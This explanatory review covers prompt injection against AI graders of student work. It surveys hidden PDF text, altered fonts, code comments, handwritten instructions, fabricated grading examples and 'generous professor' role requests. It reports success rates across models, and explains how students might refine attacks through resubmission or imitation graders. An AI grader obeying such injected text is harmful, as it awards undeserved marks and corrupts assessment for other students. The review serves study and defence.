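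In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) demonstrates this difference with an algebra quiz. He prepared two PDFs that looked the same when displayed, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second also had a sixth problem in its extractable text, along with several other hidden additions. He gave each file to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Both solved the sixth problem in the second file, although they noted that it was not on the visible page. Codex even wrote that it treated embedded notes addressed to an AI as content, not as instructions.

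Neither assistant complied with the more conspicuous hidden requests, such as one involving a cryptographic signature. The sixth problem was different because it looked like an ordinary part of the quiz. Like the false question in the classification above, it changed the task without an obvious command. Howard ran each assistant only once on each file, so the result shows that such a failure can occur but not how often. The assistants were also solving a quiz rather than grading one.

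Whether hidden text reaches the grader depends largely on how the text is extracted. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested white text on a white background with several tools. PyMuPDF, a common program for extracting text from PDFs, extracted it as ordinary text. Mistral's text recognition service did the same when given the PDF, but not when given an image of the page. ChatGPT picked up the hidden text, but Gemini did not. Two schools could therefore use the same model and template but differ in exposure because one extracts text from the file and the other from an image of the page.

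*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* used altered fonts, another way to hide an instruction besides white text. A font file links each stored character to a shape on the screen, so an altered font can display one word while the document contains another. The passage then looks normal to a teacher, with no suspicious gap. Reading the text from an image should avoid this mismatch too, because the software works from the displayed shapes, but it may introduce recognition errors.

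People already hide such text in real documents. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detection tool, reports numerous CVs with hidden prompts, almost all of which told the model to recommend the candidate. It also found hidden prompts in scientific preprints and in doctoral and coursework theses. In one thesis, the prompt seemed designed to interfere with automatic summaries. These cases do not show that students have used hidden prompts to get higher marks.

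Computer code offers another route. Programmers write comments in their code to explain it to other people, and the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, ignores them. A language model does not. In *The Compliance Paradox*, Sahoo and colleagues describe the difference as

S = V_LLM(x) \ V_comp(x)

where x is the submission, V_LLM(x) is the information that the model takes from it, V_comp(x) is the information that the compiler uses, and the backslash means "except for". S is then everything in the submission that can influence the model without changing what the program does. Besides comments, it includes the wording of variable names and text in parts of the program that never run.

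Sahoo and colleagues require that the altered code still compiles and produces the same output as the original for every input. A program that failed a test before the change will therefore still fail it afterwards, even if the model now gives it full marks, so a school can compare the model's score with test results. In the rubric from *How to Trick Your AI TA*, correctness on general and edge cases accounts for 60 of the 100 points. A school could award many of those points by running the program, and use the model only for qualities that tests don't measure well.

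Removing all comments before grading would close part of this route, but it would also prevent the model from rewarding clear comments. The same rubric gives 10 points for program format, and a teacher may want those points to reflect clear comments and sensible names. Unlike white text in a PDF, comments are visible to anyone who opens the file, so they go unnoticed only if nobody reads the code or the teacher checks only whether it runs.

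Some systems transcribe handwritten exam answers and insert the text into the template. *CHECK-MAT* (2025), which tests models on mathematics answers from Russia's Unified State Exam, inserts the student's solution as an image. A handwritten instruction could reach the model either way. With an image, the school has no typed answer to search for suspicious phrases unless it transcribes the answer separately.

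Models are quickly getting better at reading and grading handwritten answers. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report a weighted kappa of 0.727 between their best model and the original examiner, compared with an average of 0.551 between pairs of human markers. They note that the model had learned from that examiner's marks, so the comparison favours it. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) reports about 98% accuracy in recognising handwritten answers, including crossed-out ones and those written outside their boxes. Under the paper's example grading scale, recognition errors would have lowered the grade on three of 61 exams, and students would have caught all three when reviewing their results.

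That review works because students have a reason to report a mark that is too low, but they have no reason to report one that injected text has raised. Handwritten text is at least visible to anyone who looks at the script, and copying out dozens of fabricated grading examples by hand would take up much of the exam. A short instruction would take only a few seconds to write, but there seems to be no published test of how graders respond to a handwritten one.

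## How far injected text has moved scores

To measure an attack on a grader, researchers score the same answers twice, as the students wrote them and with the injected text added. Li and colleagues compare the two sets of scores in two ways. The *attack success rate* is the share of answers whose score rises:

Attack success rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[s′ᵢ > sᵢ]

Here N is the number of answers, sᵢ is the score of answer i as written, and s′ᵢ is its score with the injected text. The sum counts the answers whose scores rose. The *average score improvement* is the mean rise as a fraction of the question's score range:

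Average score improvement = (1/N) Σᵢ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ) / Rᵢ

Rᵢ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. Suppose four answers to the puddle question, which is worth 0 to 3 points, score 0, 1, 2 and 3 as written, and 3, 1, 3 and 3 with the same injected text added to each. Two of the four scores rose, so the attack success rate is 50%. The rises total 4 points and the four ranges total 12, so the average score improvement is 33%.

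A success rate counts a one-point rise the same as a jump from zero to full marks, and a few large increases can produce a high average gain. Li and colleagues therefore report both.

### Three kinds of attack on five graders

In tests published in June 2026, Li and colleagues used 30 questions with 100 real student answers to each. Most of the questions seem to come from college courses on artificial intelligence, and the rest cover school essays, chemistry and earth science. Five models served as graders: GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. All five wrote out their reasoning, and each graded every answer five times because a model's scores can vary from run to run.

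Two of the attacks were the short handwritten texts and the 32 fabricated grading examples described earlier. For the third, a version of Google's Gemma model with weakened safety training wrote the injected text and improved it by trial and error. In each round, Gemma proposed a text, the researchers added it to 20 practice answers, and Gemini 3 Flash graded them. If the new text raised the average score more than the previous best, the researchers kept it for the next round. The final test used none of the practice questions, and all five graders received the best text unchanged.

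The average success rate across all graders, attacks and subjects was 56.9%. This average seems to weight the four subjects equally, so the essays may count as much as the far more numerous questions on artificial intelligence. The handwritten texts succeeded about 66% of the time. The refined text succeeded much less often, partly because scores alone gave the attacker model little information for improving it.

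The table shows the lowest and highest results for the handwritten texts across the four subjects.

| Grader | Attack success rate | Average score improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% to 9% | about −6% to +2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% to 92% | 11% to 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% to 99% | 12% to 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% to 91% | 20% to 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 40% to 83% |

Gemini's success rate hardly changed between subjects, but its average gain was almost four times as large on earth science as on artificial intelligence, so one measure isn't enough.

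Li and colleagues conclude that commercial models generally resist injected instructions better than open ones. Claude fits this pattern, but Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, resisted the handwritten texts better than Gemini in three of the four subjects. A school therefore can't assume that a grader is safe because it comes from a large company.

The refined text also rarely worked on Claude, succeeding at most 4% of the time. It never succeeded on the chemistry questions, where the average score fell by 7.5% of the range. Claude may have marked these answers down because it noticed the injected text, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

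Fabricated grading examples worked much better against Claude than the other attacks did. They succeeded between 20% and 72% of the time, depending on the subject, and raised the average score by 3% to 24% of the scoring range. Li and colleagues attribute Claude's resistance to the other attacks to its safety training. Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions might well not protect it against fabricated examples, because they contain no such instructions.

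Li and colleagues rank fabricated examples as the strongest attack overall, but the ranking depends on the grader. Llama raised its score every time for the handwritten texts, but less consistently for the fabricated examples. Testing a grader with only one kind of injected text could therefore overstate or understate its vulnerability.

### Random variation and answers already at full marks

A language model can give the same answer different scores. Some answers will therefore score higher the second time even if the injected text has no effect, and the attack success rate includes these increases as successes.

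Rescoring an unchanged answer can produce a different result. Deng and colleagues graded short science answers ten times each with Qwen 2.5-72B. All ten runs agreed on about 86% of the answers when there were two possible labels, but on only 54% when there were five. Other graders may be more or less consistent.

If the answer hasn't changed, the second score is as likely to be lower than the first as higher. Random variation alone should therefore produce a success rate of at most 50%, and less when many scores stay the same. It can't account for Gemini's success rates of 84% to 91% or Llama's 100%.

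It could explain much of the refined text's apparent success against GPT-5-mini. On the essays, 28% of scores rose, but the average improvement was only 1.4% of the range, or about 0.04 points on a 0-to-3 scale, so either many answers lost marks or most of the gains were tiny.

A tiny gain could count as a raised score if the researchers averaged each answer's five gradings before comparing them, and their figures suggest that they did. On the artificial intelligence questions, also marked from 0 to 3, the handwritten texts raised 84% of Gemini's scores. If each of those scores had risen by at least one point, the average would have risen by at least 28% of the range, but the reported improvement was 20%. A fall in the other scores could explain the difference, but fractional gains seem more likely. With averaging, an answer that first received five 2s would count as a success if one later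 grading was a 3 and the other four were still 2s.

Grading the unmodified answers a second time would show how many scores rise without an injection. Li and colleagues report no such control, but they do test whether the average improvements are statistically significant. For the handwritten texts, the improvements are significant in every subject for the four graders other than Claude, whereas GPT-5-mini's results for the refined text are mostly not significant. A low success rate in this study therefore does not measure the share of students who would gain from trying the attack.

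Answers that already have full marks lower the measured success rate, because their scores can't rise and they count as failures even if the grader would have followed the injected text. If a fifth of the answers start at full marks, the highest possible success rate is 80%. An observed rate of 60% would then mean the attack worked on three quarters of the answers that had room to improve.

Llama's 100% success rate implies that none of the answers it graded had a perfect score before the attack, which would be surprising for so many real answers if Llama marked fairly. Its largest average improvement, 83% of the range, also means the original scores in that case averaged at most 17%. So part of the effect comes from Llama's harsh marking before the attack. A more generous grader that followed the injected instructions just as often would show a smaller gain.

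### Essays and short exam answers

Three other studies report how far injected text raised scores, but on different scales. Dividing each study's average rise by the range of its scale makes the results easier to compare.

| Study | Grader | Material | Average rise | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karjus and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 100 school essays | 6.43 points out of 27 | 24% |
| Anghel and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 428 short exam answers | 1.23 points on a scale of 1 to 10 | 14% |
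| Sahoo and colleagues | Six models | Incorrect programs | 3.25 points out of 100 | 3% |

Karjus and colleagues took a random sample of 100 Estonian year 9 essays and added a sentence to the end of each, in which they claimed to override the grading instructions and demanded the highest score. They told GPT-4.1 in the prompt that the essay was inside triple quotation marks, but didn't warn it about instructions in the essay. Every essay's score rose, by between 2 and 16 points.

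The researchers describe most of the gains as small, but the average gain is more than twice GPT-4.1's usual error of 2.94 points on these exams. GPT-4.1 gave an average of about 17.8 points across the full set of year 9 essays. If the sample was typical, the injected sentence raised this to about 24.2, closing roughly 70% of the gap to full marks.

GPT-4.1 graded each of the nine criteria in a separate call that included the injected sentence, so the sentence had nine chances to raise the total. This could explain why every essay's total rose even though many remained well below full marks. Karjus and colleagues say that their test wasn't systematic, and it covered only one model and one injected sentence. But random variation is unlikely to explain the increases, since all 100 totals rose by at least 2 points.

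Anghel and colleagues tested four injected texts on exam answers in machine learning and computer networking. Their grader was a 7-billion-parameter open model from Mistral, which is small by current standards. Without any defence, the median score rose by 1 point, and at least a quarter of the scores rose by 4 or more. The average gain was 1.95 points in networking and 0.57 in machine learning.

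An attack counted as successful only if it added at least 2 points to the score. A false rubric worked best, succeeding 54% of the time and raising scores by an average of 2.15 points. A hidden instruction succeeded 44% of the time, a direct order 42%, and giving the grader a new role 33%.

This grader always chose the most probable next token, so repeated runs on the same text should give almost the same score. Even so, some score changes may not result from obeying the injected text. In machine learning, at least a quarter of the attacked answers lost 2 points or more. The text assigning a new role raised a third of the scores by at least 2 points, which alone would lift the average by at least 0.66 points. The average rose by only 0.34, so other answers must have lost points.

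A small model's score may shift when any text is added to an answer. To tell this apart from the model following an injected instruction, researchers could add a harmless sentence of the same length instead and compare the scores. Regrading the unchanged answer would not be enough, because this grader would give it the same score again.

Milani and colleagues designed their experiment around grade boundaries, which often matter more to students than an average. They used 32 real assignments from a university business course, marked from 0 to 12, and ran about 500 evaluations with six language models. The hidden text was an instruction to give either a pass or a grade in the top band. They tested, for example, whether a failing assignment could pass and whether a good one could reach the top band. They excluded assignments that a model had already placed in the top band, which had no room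 to improve.

Sorting the assignments by each model's own first grade creates another problem, because some will have landed in the failing group through an unluckily low score. These would tend to rise on a second grading even without an attack. Grading each assignment several times before sorting would reduce this effect.

In preliminary trials, some models gave the requested grade with comments that didn't match it, and others mentioned the request in their feedback. Milani and colleagues then revised the hidden text to prevent both. A mismatch between the grade and the comments is a useful warning sign, but its absence doesn't show that an assignment is free of hidden instructions.

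The researchers also compared grading assignments one at a time with grading a whole class in a single session. In a shared session, the model's input still includes earlier assignments when it grades later ones, so one student's hidden text could affect another student's grade. The researchers expected injected text to have more effect in shared sessions. A teacher can avoid the risk to other students by starting a new session for each assignment.

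### Program code

The effects of different attacks on program code varied enormously around the 3% average. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo and colleagues report results for 17 techniques on six models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They deliberately chose incorrect programs, so scores had plenty of room to rise.

Asking the grader to act as a generous professor succeeded 88% of the time and inflated scores by an average of 51 points out of 100. Presenting the request as part of a research study inflated scores by an average of 19 points. This second technique succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4.1 Mini and 81% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no more than 39% against any of the four open models. The other 15 techniques together left scores about 1 point below the correct mark on average.

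A student who picked one of the 17 techniques at random would probably gain little. But students can share a text that works, so the most effective technique is a better guide to the risk than the average one.

These success rates are not directly comparable with the others. Sahoo and colleagues compare the score after the attack with the mark the program deserved, and count the attack as a success if the score is more than 15% too high. A lenient grader could give a score that high without any injected text. One persuasive technique had a 12% success rate even though its scores averaged 12 points below the correct mark, so some of those successes may be ordinary grading errors.

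The sample behind each result also seems much smaller than the headline figure of 25,000 submissions. Almost all the success rates for individual models are exact multiples of 1/122, which suggests that each is based on 122 programs. A success rate of 30% would then have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That margin hardly matters for the generous professor, but many of the differences between weaker techniques are too small to interpret.

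The reported averages are also inconsistent. The text gives Llama 3.1 an average success rate of 66%, but the table gives 40%, which matches the individual results. The ranking of the models is therefore less reliable than the finding that one technique worked on all six.

That technique was the strongest attack on code graders, but a similar request was the weakest of the four that Anghel and colleagues tested. The models, wording and subjects all differed, so there is no reason to expect either ranking to hold generally.

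### When the injected text replaces the answer

Deng and colleagues seem to contradict all of this. They report that Qwen 2.5-72B rejected more than 90% of attacks and conclude that grading against a rubric is a surprisingly strong defence. Their attacks included empty replies such as "I don't know", text that praised the answer or told the grader to accept it, and text that imitated the format of a score.

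This study replaced the student's answer with the same fixed text each time, whereas the other studies kept a real answer and added text to it. If a question asks why topaz is harder than other minerals and the reply contains only praise for itself, the grader can mark it as irrelevant without recognising an attack. A real answer can earn some credit on its own, so the injected text only has to raise the score.

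When Deng and colleagues replaced the answer with the single word "solution", the grader awarded full or partial credit 9.6% of the time. In one case, it praised the student for an explanation that it had apparently constructed from the reference answer. Replies that praised their own quality earned credit less often, and the grader rejected about 95% of them. The word "solution" contains no instruction, so these results partly measure how the grader handles an empty answer.

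*GradingAttack*, by Li and colleagues at Jinan University, used the same collection of science answers and smaller models from the same Qwen 2.5 family. They kept the students' answers and asked the grader to pretend that an answer was correct. The success rate was 76% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 99.9% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Deng's model has 72 billion parameters, and its size may have helped it resist the attack. But these results show that neither the Qwen 2.5 family nor this set of questions is inherently resistant.

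Li and colleagues put their text at the end of the whole prompt, though, where a student usually can't write. They measured the effect of this choice on questions from China's university entrance exam:

| Position of the injected text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Before the student's answer | 15% |
| After the student's answer | 30% |
| At both ends of the student's answer | 21% |
| At the end of the whole prompt | 49% |

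A student could use any of the first three positions. Moving the text from the end of the prompt to the end of the answer reduced its success rate by about two fifths. The headline averages in *GradingAttack*, 38% to 49% across five collections, therefore probably overstate what a student could achieve with the same text. Language models wrote the answers in four of those collections, and only the science answers came from real students.

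The study compared two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained only to continue text and the other trained further to follow instructions. On the science answers, the attack succeeded 3% of the time against the first version and 76% against the second. The pattern was similar in the other collections. We would expect this if the attack works by exploiting the ability to follow instructions, although the first version may also have been worse at producing any valid grade.

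A single result establishes little about how easily injected text can move a model's scores. The handwritten texts from the June 2026 study raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores every time, but the *GradingAttack* text succeeded only 5% of the time on the science answers. The studies used different questions, wording and scoring scales, and *GradingAttack* counted only a change from incorrect to correct as a success, rather than any rise in score.

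None of these studies gives one grader the same injected text both by itself and after a real answer, which would be the cleanest way to resolve the disagreement with Deng and colleagues. For now, Deng and colleagues' result is reassuring about students who submit injected text instead of an answer, but it provides little evidence about students who add injected text to a real answer.

### Newer models and real students

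These studies don't cover the later GPT, Claude and Gemini models that a school might use today. Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance to handwritten texts suggests that better training can help, but its vulnerability to fabricated examples shows that results for one attack may not hold for another. A new model needs its own test, with the template and question type the school will use.

The studies also don't measure how often students try to inject instructions, because the researchers added the injected text themselves in every experiment. Li and colleagues at Jinan University cite older reviews in which 70% to 86% of students admitted to cheating at some point during college. But those reviews predate language models and cover cheating of every kind, so they don't show how many students would use this method. Hidden prompts have been found in CVs and theses, but those cases don't show how common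 the technique is in exams either.

An exam board couldn't tell from its average scores how many students were injecting text. If one essay in 200 contained injected text and each such essay gained 6.43 points, as in the Estonian test, the overall average would rise by only 0.03 points out of 27, far too little to notice. To find out, the board would have to search the submissions, including any text that doesn't appear on the page.

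## How the exposure differs from an open conversation

Most research on prompt injection concerns chatbots and *agents*, which are language models that act through software tools such as an email account or a code editor. A student taking an exam submits once and sees only a mark, so they have far less opportunity to test and refine an attack than people who attack those systems. Some of these restrictions make an attack harder, but others matter less than they seem to, because a student who already has a text that works doesn't need to learn anything from the grader.

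### The student as an attacker

Li and colleagues apply their threat model to homework and online assessments as well as exams. They express the student's goal as a search for one piece of text, x, that raises scores as much as possible across many questions and answers:

x* = argmax_x Σᵢⱼ [f(qᵢ, a′ᵢⱼ, rᵢ) − f(qᵢ, aᵢⱼ, rᵢ)]

Here f is the grader's score, qᵢ is a question, rᵢ is its rubric, aᵢⱼ is student j's answer, and a′ᵢⱼ is that answer with x added. The same x appears in every term of the sum, which makes the injection universal. A student can't calculate the sum because they have neither the grader nor the rubrics. They can only guess a good x, copy one from somebody else, or try texts on a substitute grader.

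The three attacks in the study need different amounts of access. The handwritten texts need none, and the fabricated grading examples need only some old or invented questions and answers. The refined text needs repeated scores from a working grader, which a student who submits once doesn't get. Li and colleagues supplied those scores through practice questions and a stand-in grader, so their results for the refined text apply to a student who has had that kind of practice.

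*GradingAttack* assumes a much stronger attacker. One of its methods adds a string of tokens to the grading prompt and replaces them one at a time, choosing tokens that make the desired verdict more likely. The attacker needs the whole grading prompt and the model's weights to do this. Li and colleagues at Jinan University also rate an attack more highly if it leaves the grader's overall accuracy almost unchanged, so that nobody notices. This would matter to someone who could tamper with many students' answers, but one candidate among hundreds hardly affects overall accuracy, whatever they write.

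### Graders, chatbots and agents

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each attacker controlled part of something the agent would process, such as an email, web page or code file. The attacker had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, usually, leave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a successful attack makes the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

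Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. These rates aren't comparable with the higher rates for graders, because the competition counted each participant's failed experiments as attempts and most scenarios required two things at once.

The attacker can also be the user. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) considers someone who extracts a secret from a company's assistant by questioning it over many turns, learning a little more from each harmless-looking reply.

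The table compares a single-submission grader with an *open conversational deployment*, meaning a chatbot or tutor that exchanges free text with a user over many turns. The second column includes chatbots that can use tools.

| | Single-submission grader | Open conversational deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | One submission, with no dialogue | Many messages, each of which can build on the last reply |
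| Feedback | Usually only a score | A written reply to every message, sometimes with visible reasoning |
| Knowledge of the instructions | The student normally hasn't seen the template or rubric | The user can probe for them; competitors in the study by Dziemian and colleagues saw the preceding conversation |
| Attacker's aim | A higher mark | Forbidden content, private data or a harmful action |
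| Range of outputs | A few valid scores | Any text, and any action the tools allow |
| Tools and private data within reach | Usually no tools; the prompt contains the rubric and reference answer | Possibly email, files, code and company records |
| Who sees the result | The student and the school see the score, but perhaps nobody reads the grader's reasoning | The user sees the reply, but may not notice the actions behind it |

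The conversational column covers both direct and indirect prompt injection. Like an exam candidate, someone who plants text in an email or on a web page usually can't converse with the system, but the candidate does learn their own mark.

### What a single submission rules out

A chatbot user can begin with a harmless request and move towards a forbidden one in small steps, rewording whatever the model refuses. A candidate has to put the whole attack into one submission before seeing any response. Fabricated grading examples partly make up for this, because each one looks like an earlier decision by the grader, so a long submission can imitate a history of such decisions.

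The candidate also has no written reply to learn from. A chatbot's refusal often shows which part of a request caused it, but a candidate who gets 1 point out of 3 doesn't know whether the grader ignored the injected text, partly followed it or deducted marks for it.

The student usually can't make a grader take harmful actions or reveal private data. The prompt does contain the rubric and reference answer, which other students might want if the school reuses the question. But if the software returns only a number, the student would have to make the grader encode this material in the marks. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* limits such leaks to at most T × C bits over T turns, where C is the most bits one reply can carry.

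A score from 0 to 3 carries at most 2 bits, which limits how much a grader can leak through it. A random letter of the alphabet holds log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits, so leaking even one would take three submissions. The protection is weaker if the school lets the grader search course files or write comments to students, because these give it more ways to leak information.

### How much a score reveals

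Information theory measures a result by how much uncertainty it removes. A result with K equally likely values carries log₂(K) bits, so a score from 0 to 3 carries log₂(4) = 2 bits if all four scores are equally likely, and less otherwise. On a pass-or-fail question that nine students in ten pass, the result carries about 0.47 bits instead of 1.

The table gives the maximum for several ways of reporting marks, assuming that graders award whole points.

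| What the student receives | Possible results | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| One score from 0 to 3 | 4 | 2 bits |
| One grade from 0 to 12, as in the business course that Milani and colleagues studied | 13 | 3.7 bits |
| The total for an Estonian year 9 essay, from 0 to 27 | 28 | 4.8 bits |
| All nine criterion scores for that essay | 262,144 | 18 bits |

A student who injects instructions can use only part of the information in a score, because the score also depends on the quality of the answer and the student doesn't see what the same answer would have earned without the injected text. Whether the injection raised the score has only two possible answers, so one score can give the student at most 1 bit of information about it, and usually gives much less.

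Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, relate this kind of information to the number of attempts an attacker needs:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

N is the number of queries, ε is the chance of failure the attacker will accept, and I is the information each response carries about what the attacker wants to know. For a 1% chance of failure, log₂(100) is about 6.6, so the attacker would need at least 7 queries at 1 bit per query, or at least 67 at a tenth of a bit.

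Kaneko and Baldwin tested how the number of queries an attack needs depends on how much the model reveals. Their attacks on seven models tried to extract hidden instructions, obtain forbidden content or recover text that the researchers had trained a model to forget. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries, while those who also saw its reasoning needed a few dozen. None of the models was acting as a grader, so these numbers don't apply directly to grading. But a score alone should reveal less than a written answer, which suggests that a student could hardly develop an attack just from exam results.

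The limit applies to attackers who still need to learn from the model's responses. In the experiments, the number of queries needed fell in proportion to the information revealed only when the attack method adapted to earlier responses, not when it worked through fixed rewordings. A candidate with a prepared text is like an attacker using fixed rewordings, since withholding feedback can't stop a text that works the first time.

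Li and colleagues took their refinement method from research on chatbots, where the attacking model reads the target's written replies. They expected scores to help an attacker because a number is a more direct signal of progress. But the refined texts did worse than the handwritten ones, even on Gemini 3 Flash, the grader used to refine them. After examining the generated texts, the researchers concluded that scores don't show why an attempt failed, so the attacking model had little to guide its next revision.

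A shortage of information doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Each round returned scores for 20 practice answers, which on a 0-to-3 scale could amount to 40 bits, 20 times what a candidate gets from one question. The attacking model, Gemma, also saw its previous attempts and its reasoning about them, and its prompt suggested much the same types of attack as the handwritten texts use. A search that starts with the same ideas and keeps its best result might be expected to do nearly as well as the handwritten texts.

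Gemma may therefore have been a poor attacker, or the search may have been too short. Li and colleagues could test their explanation by rerunning the search and letting Gemma read the grader's reasoning. If the refined text then became much stronger, the lack of written feedback would be the likely cause.

### What remains of the attack

Someone who plants text on a web page can't be sure that an agent will visit it. Researchers often remove this uncertainty from their tests. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes 129 browser tests that Anthropic selected so that the agent always encounters the attack. A student who plants text in an answer has the same certainty in real use, provided the text survives extraction, because the grader has to process every answer to mark it.

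The student also needs to know less than an attacker in an open conversation. Dziemian and colleagues told their competitors which action to trigger, but note that real attackers would have to discover details such as the names of tools or the identifier of an email. A student wants a higher score from every grader, and can try to get it without knowing the question. The same template is used for every candidate, so a text that works for one student will probably work for others. Students who share their results can also learn more about the grader than any could alone.

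Competitors had to work to hide what the agent had done. The harmful actions were related to the agent's task, so they didn't look completely out of place, but they were still plainly against the user's wishes. A student may not need to hide what the grader did, because awarding a 3 is part of a grader's normal work and the recorded score looks ordinary.

A model's written comments don't reliably reveal an injected instruction. In an experiment by Milani and colleagues, Microsoft's Copilot gave one assignment 3 points out of 12 and described it as incomplete and poorly structured. When the assignment contained a hidden request for a top grade, Copilot gave it a 9 and wrote that it addressed the key points. DeepSeek and Grok also gave it a 9, but their comments still described serious weaknesses.

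Blocking dangerous actions can help protect an agent from injected instructions, but this safeguard is difficult to reproduce in a grader. Anthropic's strongest protection for browser agents combines it with a check of incoming text for injections. This protection reduced the success rate of professional testers' attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%. A school can also check incoming answers for injections, but to check whether a score is deserved, it has to mark the answer again.

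### Who may give instructions

A chatbot has to obey some of the people who write to it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, an application's developer or the user. Under the October 2025 version of the specification (OpenAI, 2025), the model should follow developers' and users' instructions except for certain categories, such as those that could cause harm.

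A user can legitimately ask a chatbot to play a role, disregard an earlier request or assess a draft generously. Banning all such requests would make the chatbot much less useful, so it has to judge each instruction individually.

A grader doesn't need to make these judgements about a student's answer. The answer is only evidence of what the student knows, so nothing in it has the authority to change the question, the rubric or the task, not even a polite or reasonable-sounding request. Karjus and colleagues suggest putting a rule like this in the prompt.

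An apparent exception arises when exam rules let candidates cross out a first attempt and ask the examiner to mark the second. The request affects what the grader should mark, but its authority comes from the exam rules. A school can write this permission into the template and limit it to the choice between attempts.

By default, models were to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information under the 2024 version of OpenAI's specification, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the later version also ranks untrusted data last and ignores it by default. A student's answer is untrusted data, but a model may not apply the rule to it if the template doesn't make that clear. The template that Li and colleagues used has explicit markers at the start and end of the rubric, but only a heading for the student's answer. If a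 school sends the whole template as a user message, the model could wrongly treat a sentence in the answer as an instruction from the user, who does have authority.

OpenAI's tests suggest that models are still worse at resisting attacks hidden in material they process than attacks made directly by users. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by users and an average of 3.77% of attacks hidden in material such as emails and files. The two sets of tests also differed in other ways, so the source of the attack may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI ran the tests on agents, and neither set exactly matches a grader that receives answers in a user message.

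### Where the restrictions weaken

The restrictions come from how a school runs an assessment, and ordinary teaching practices can relax them. Researchers have tested grading in batches, but there seem to be no published measurements of how the other practices below affect attacks on graders. The claims about those practices are therefore inferences, supported where possible by evidence from other systems.

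**Resubmission.** A homework platform may let students submit several times, and repeated attempts help people who attack agents. On a test set built from the same series of competitions, Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% within 15. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.2% and 2.0%. If every attempt against Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The lower observed figure suggests that some scenarios resist many different attacks.

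Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't get repeated attempts, and that each attempt increases the chance of detection. Students who can resubmit do get repeated attempts, and their risk of detection rises only if somebody checks the submissions. They can also compare the scores that the same answer earns with and without the injected instructions. If only the best score counts, a failed attempt doesn't lower their grade.

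**Returned explanations.** Students often need to know why they lost marks, and written feedback is one reason to use a language model as a grader. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes a GPT-4 grader in a computer science course that told students how to improve. The course's usual grader told them only whether they were right or wrong, which is at most 1 bit of information. The researchers had to instruct GPT-4 not to give away the correct answer immediately, so a grader that writes to students can leak its reference answer even without an attack.

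Kaneko and Baldwin's results suggest that explanations could make an attack much easier to develop, although feedback for a student reveals less than a model's full reasoning. Waiting to release feedback until the marks are final would protect that exam but not necessarily the next one, because whatever students learn about the grader remains useful as long as the school keeps using that grader.

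If a rubric is published, a student can write injected text that refers to the real criteria and imitates their style, which might make a false change to the rubric more convincing. But the handwritten texts in the June 2026 study often worked without any knowledge of the rubric, so keeping it secret would provide limited protection and would deprive honest students of a useful guide to what the teacher expects.

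A student can rehearse an injection on an imitation grader, built by giving a similar, publicly available model a plausible template and rubric. The imitation can return its full reasoning as often as the student likes, giving them written feedback that the real grader does not provide. A text that works on the imitation may still fail in the exam.

Evidence from agents suggests that attacks can transfer between models, but not reliably. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. They also released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open model, but not on any of the closed commercial models. The team chose these attacks because they hadn't transferred, so the number doesn't show how often transfer fails. In grading, the large differences between Llama and Claude suggest that success on a small open model is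 weak evidence that an attack will work on a stronger one.

**Several answers in one prompt.** A teacher can upload a whole class's work to a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot and ask for all the grades at once. Contrary to what Milani and colleagues expected, their attacks did worse in such shared sessions on all six chatbots they tested:

| Hidden request for a grade in the top band | One assignment per session | All assignments in one session |
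|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% for every chatbot | 9% to 63% |
| Average rise, out of 12 points | about 3.8 to 5.6 | about 0.4 to 2.0 |

The chatbots were more lenient when they graded assignments together, even without an attack, and four of the six failed nobody. This leniency doesn't explain the lower success rate, because it would leave less room for a grade to rise but would also bring the top band closer. The other assignments may have diluted the effect of the injected text. Milani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that shared sessions amplify bias, partly because the reasons the chatbots gave became less consistent with their grades. The researchers rated the coherence of each batch but don't report separately how much other students' grades changed. A shared session may therefore reduce the attacker's gain while exposing the rest of the class to the injected text.

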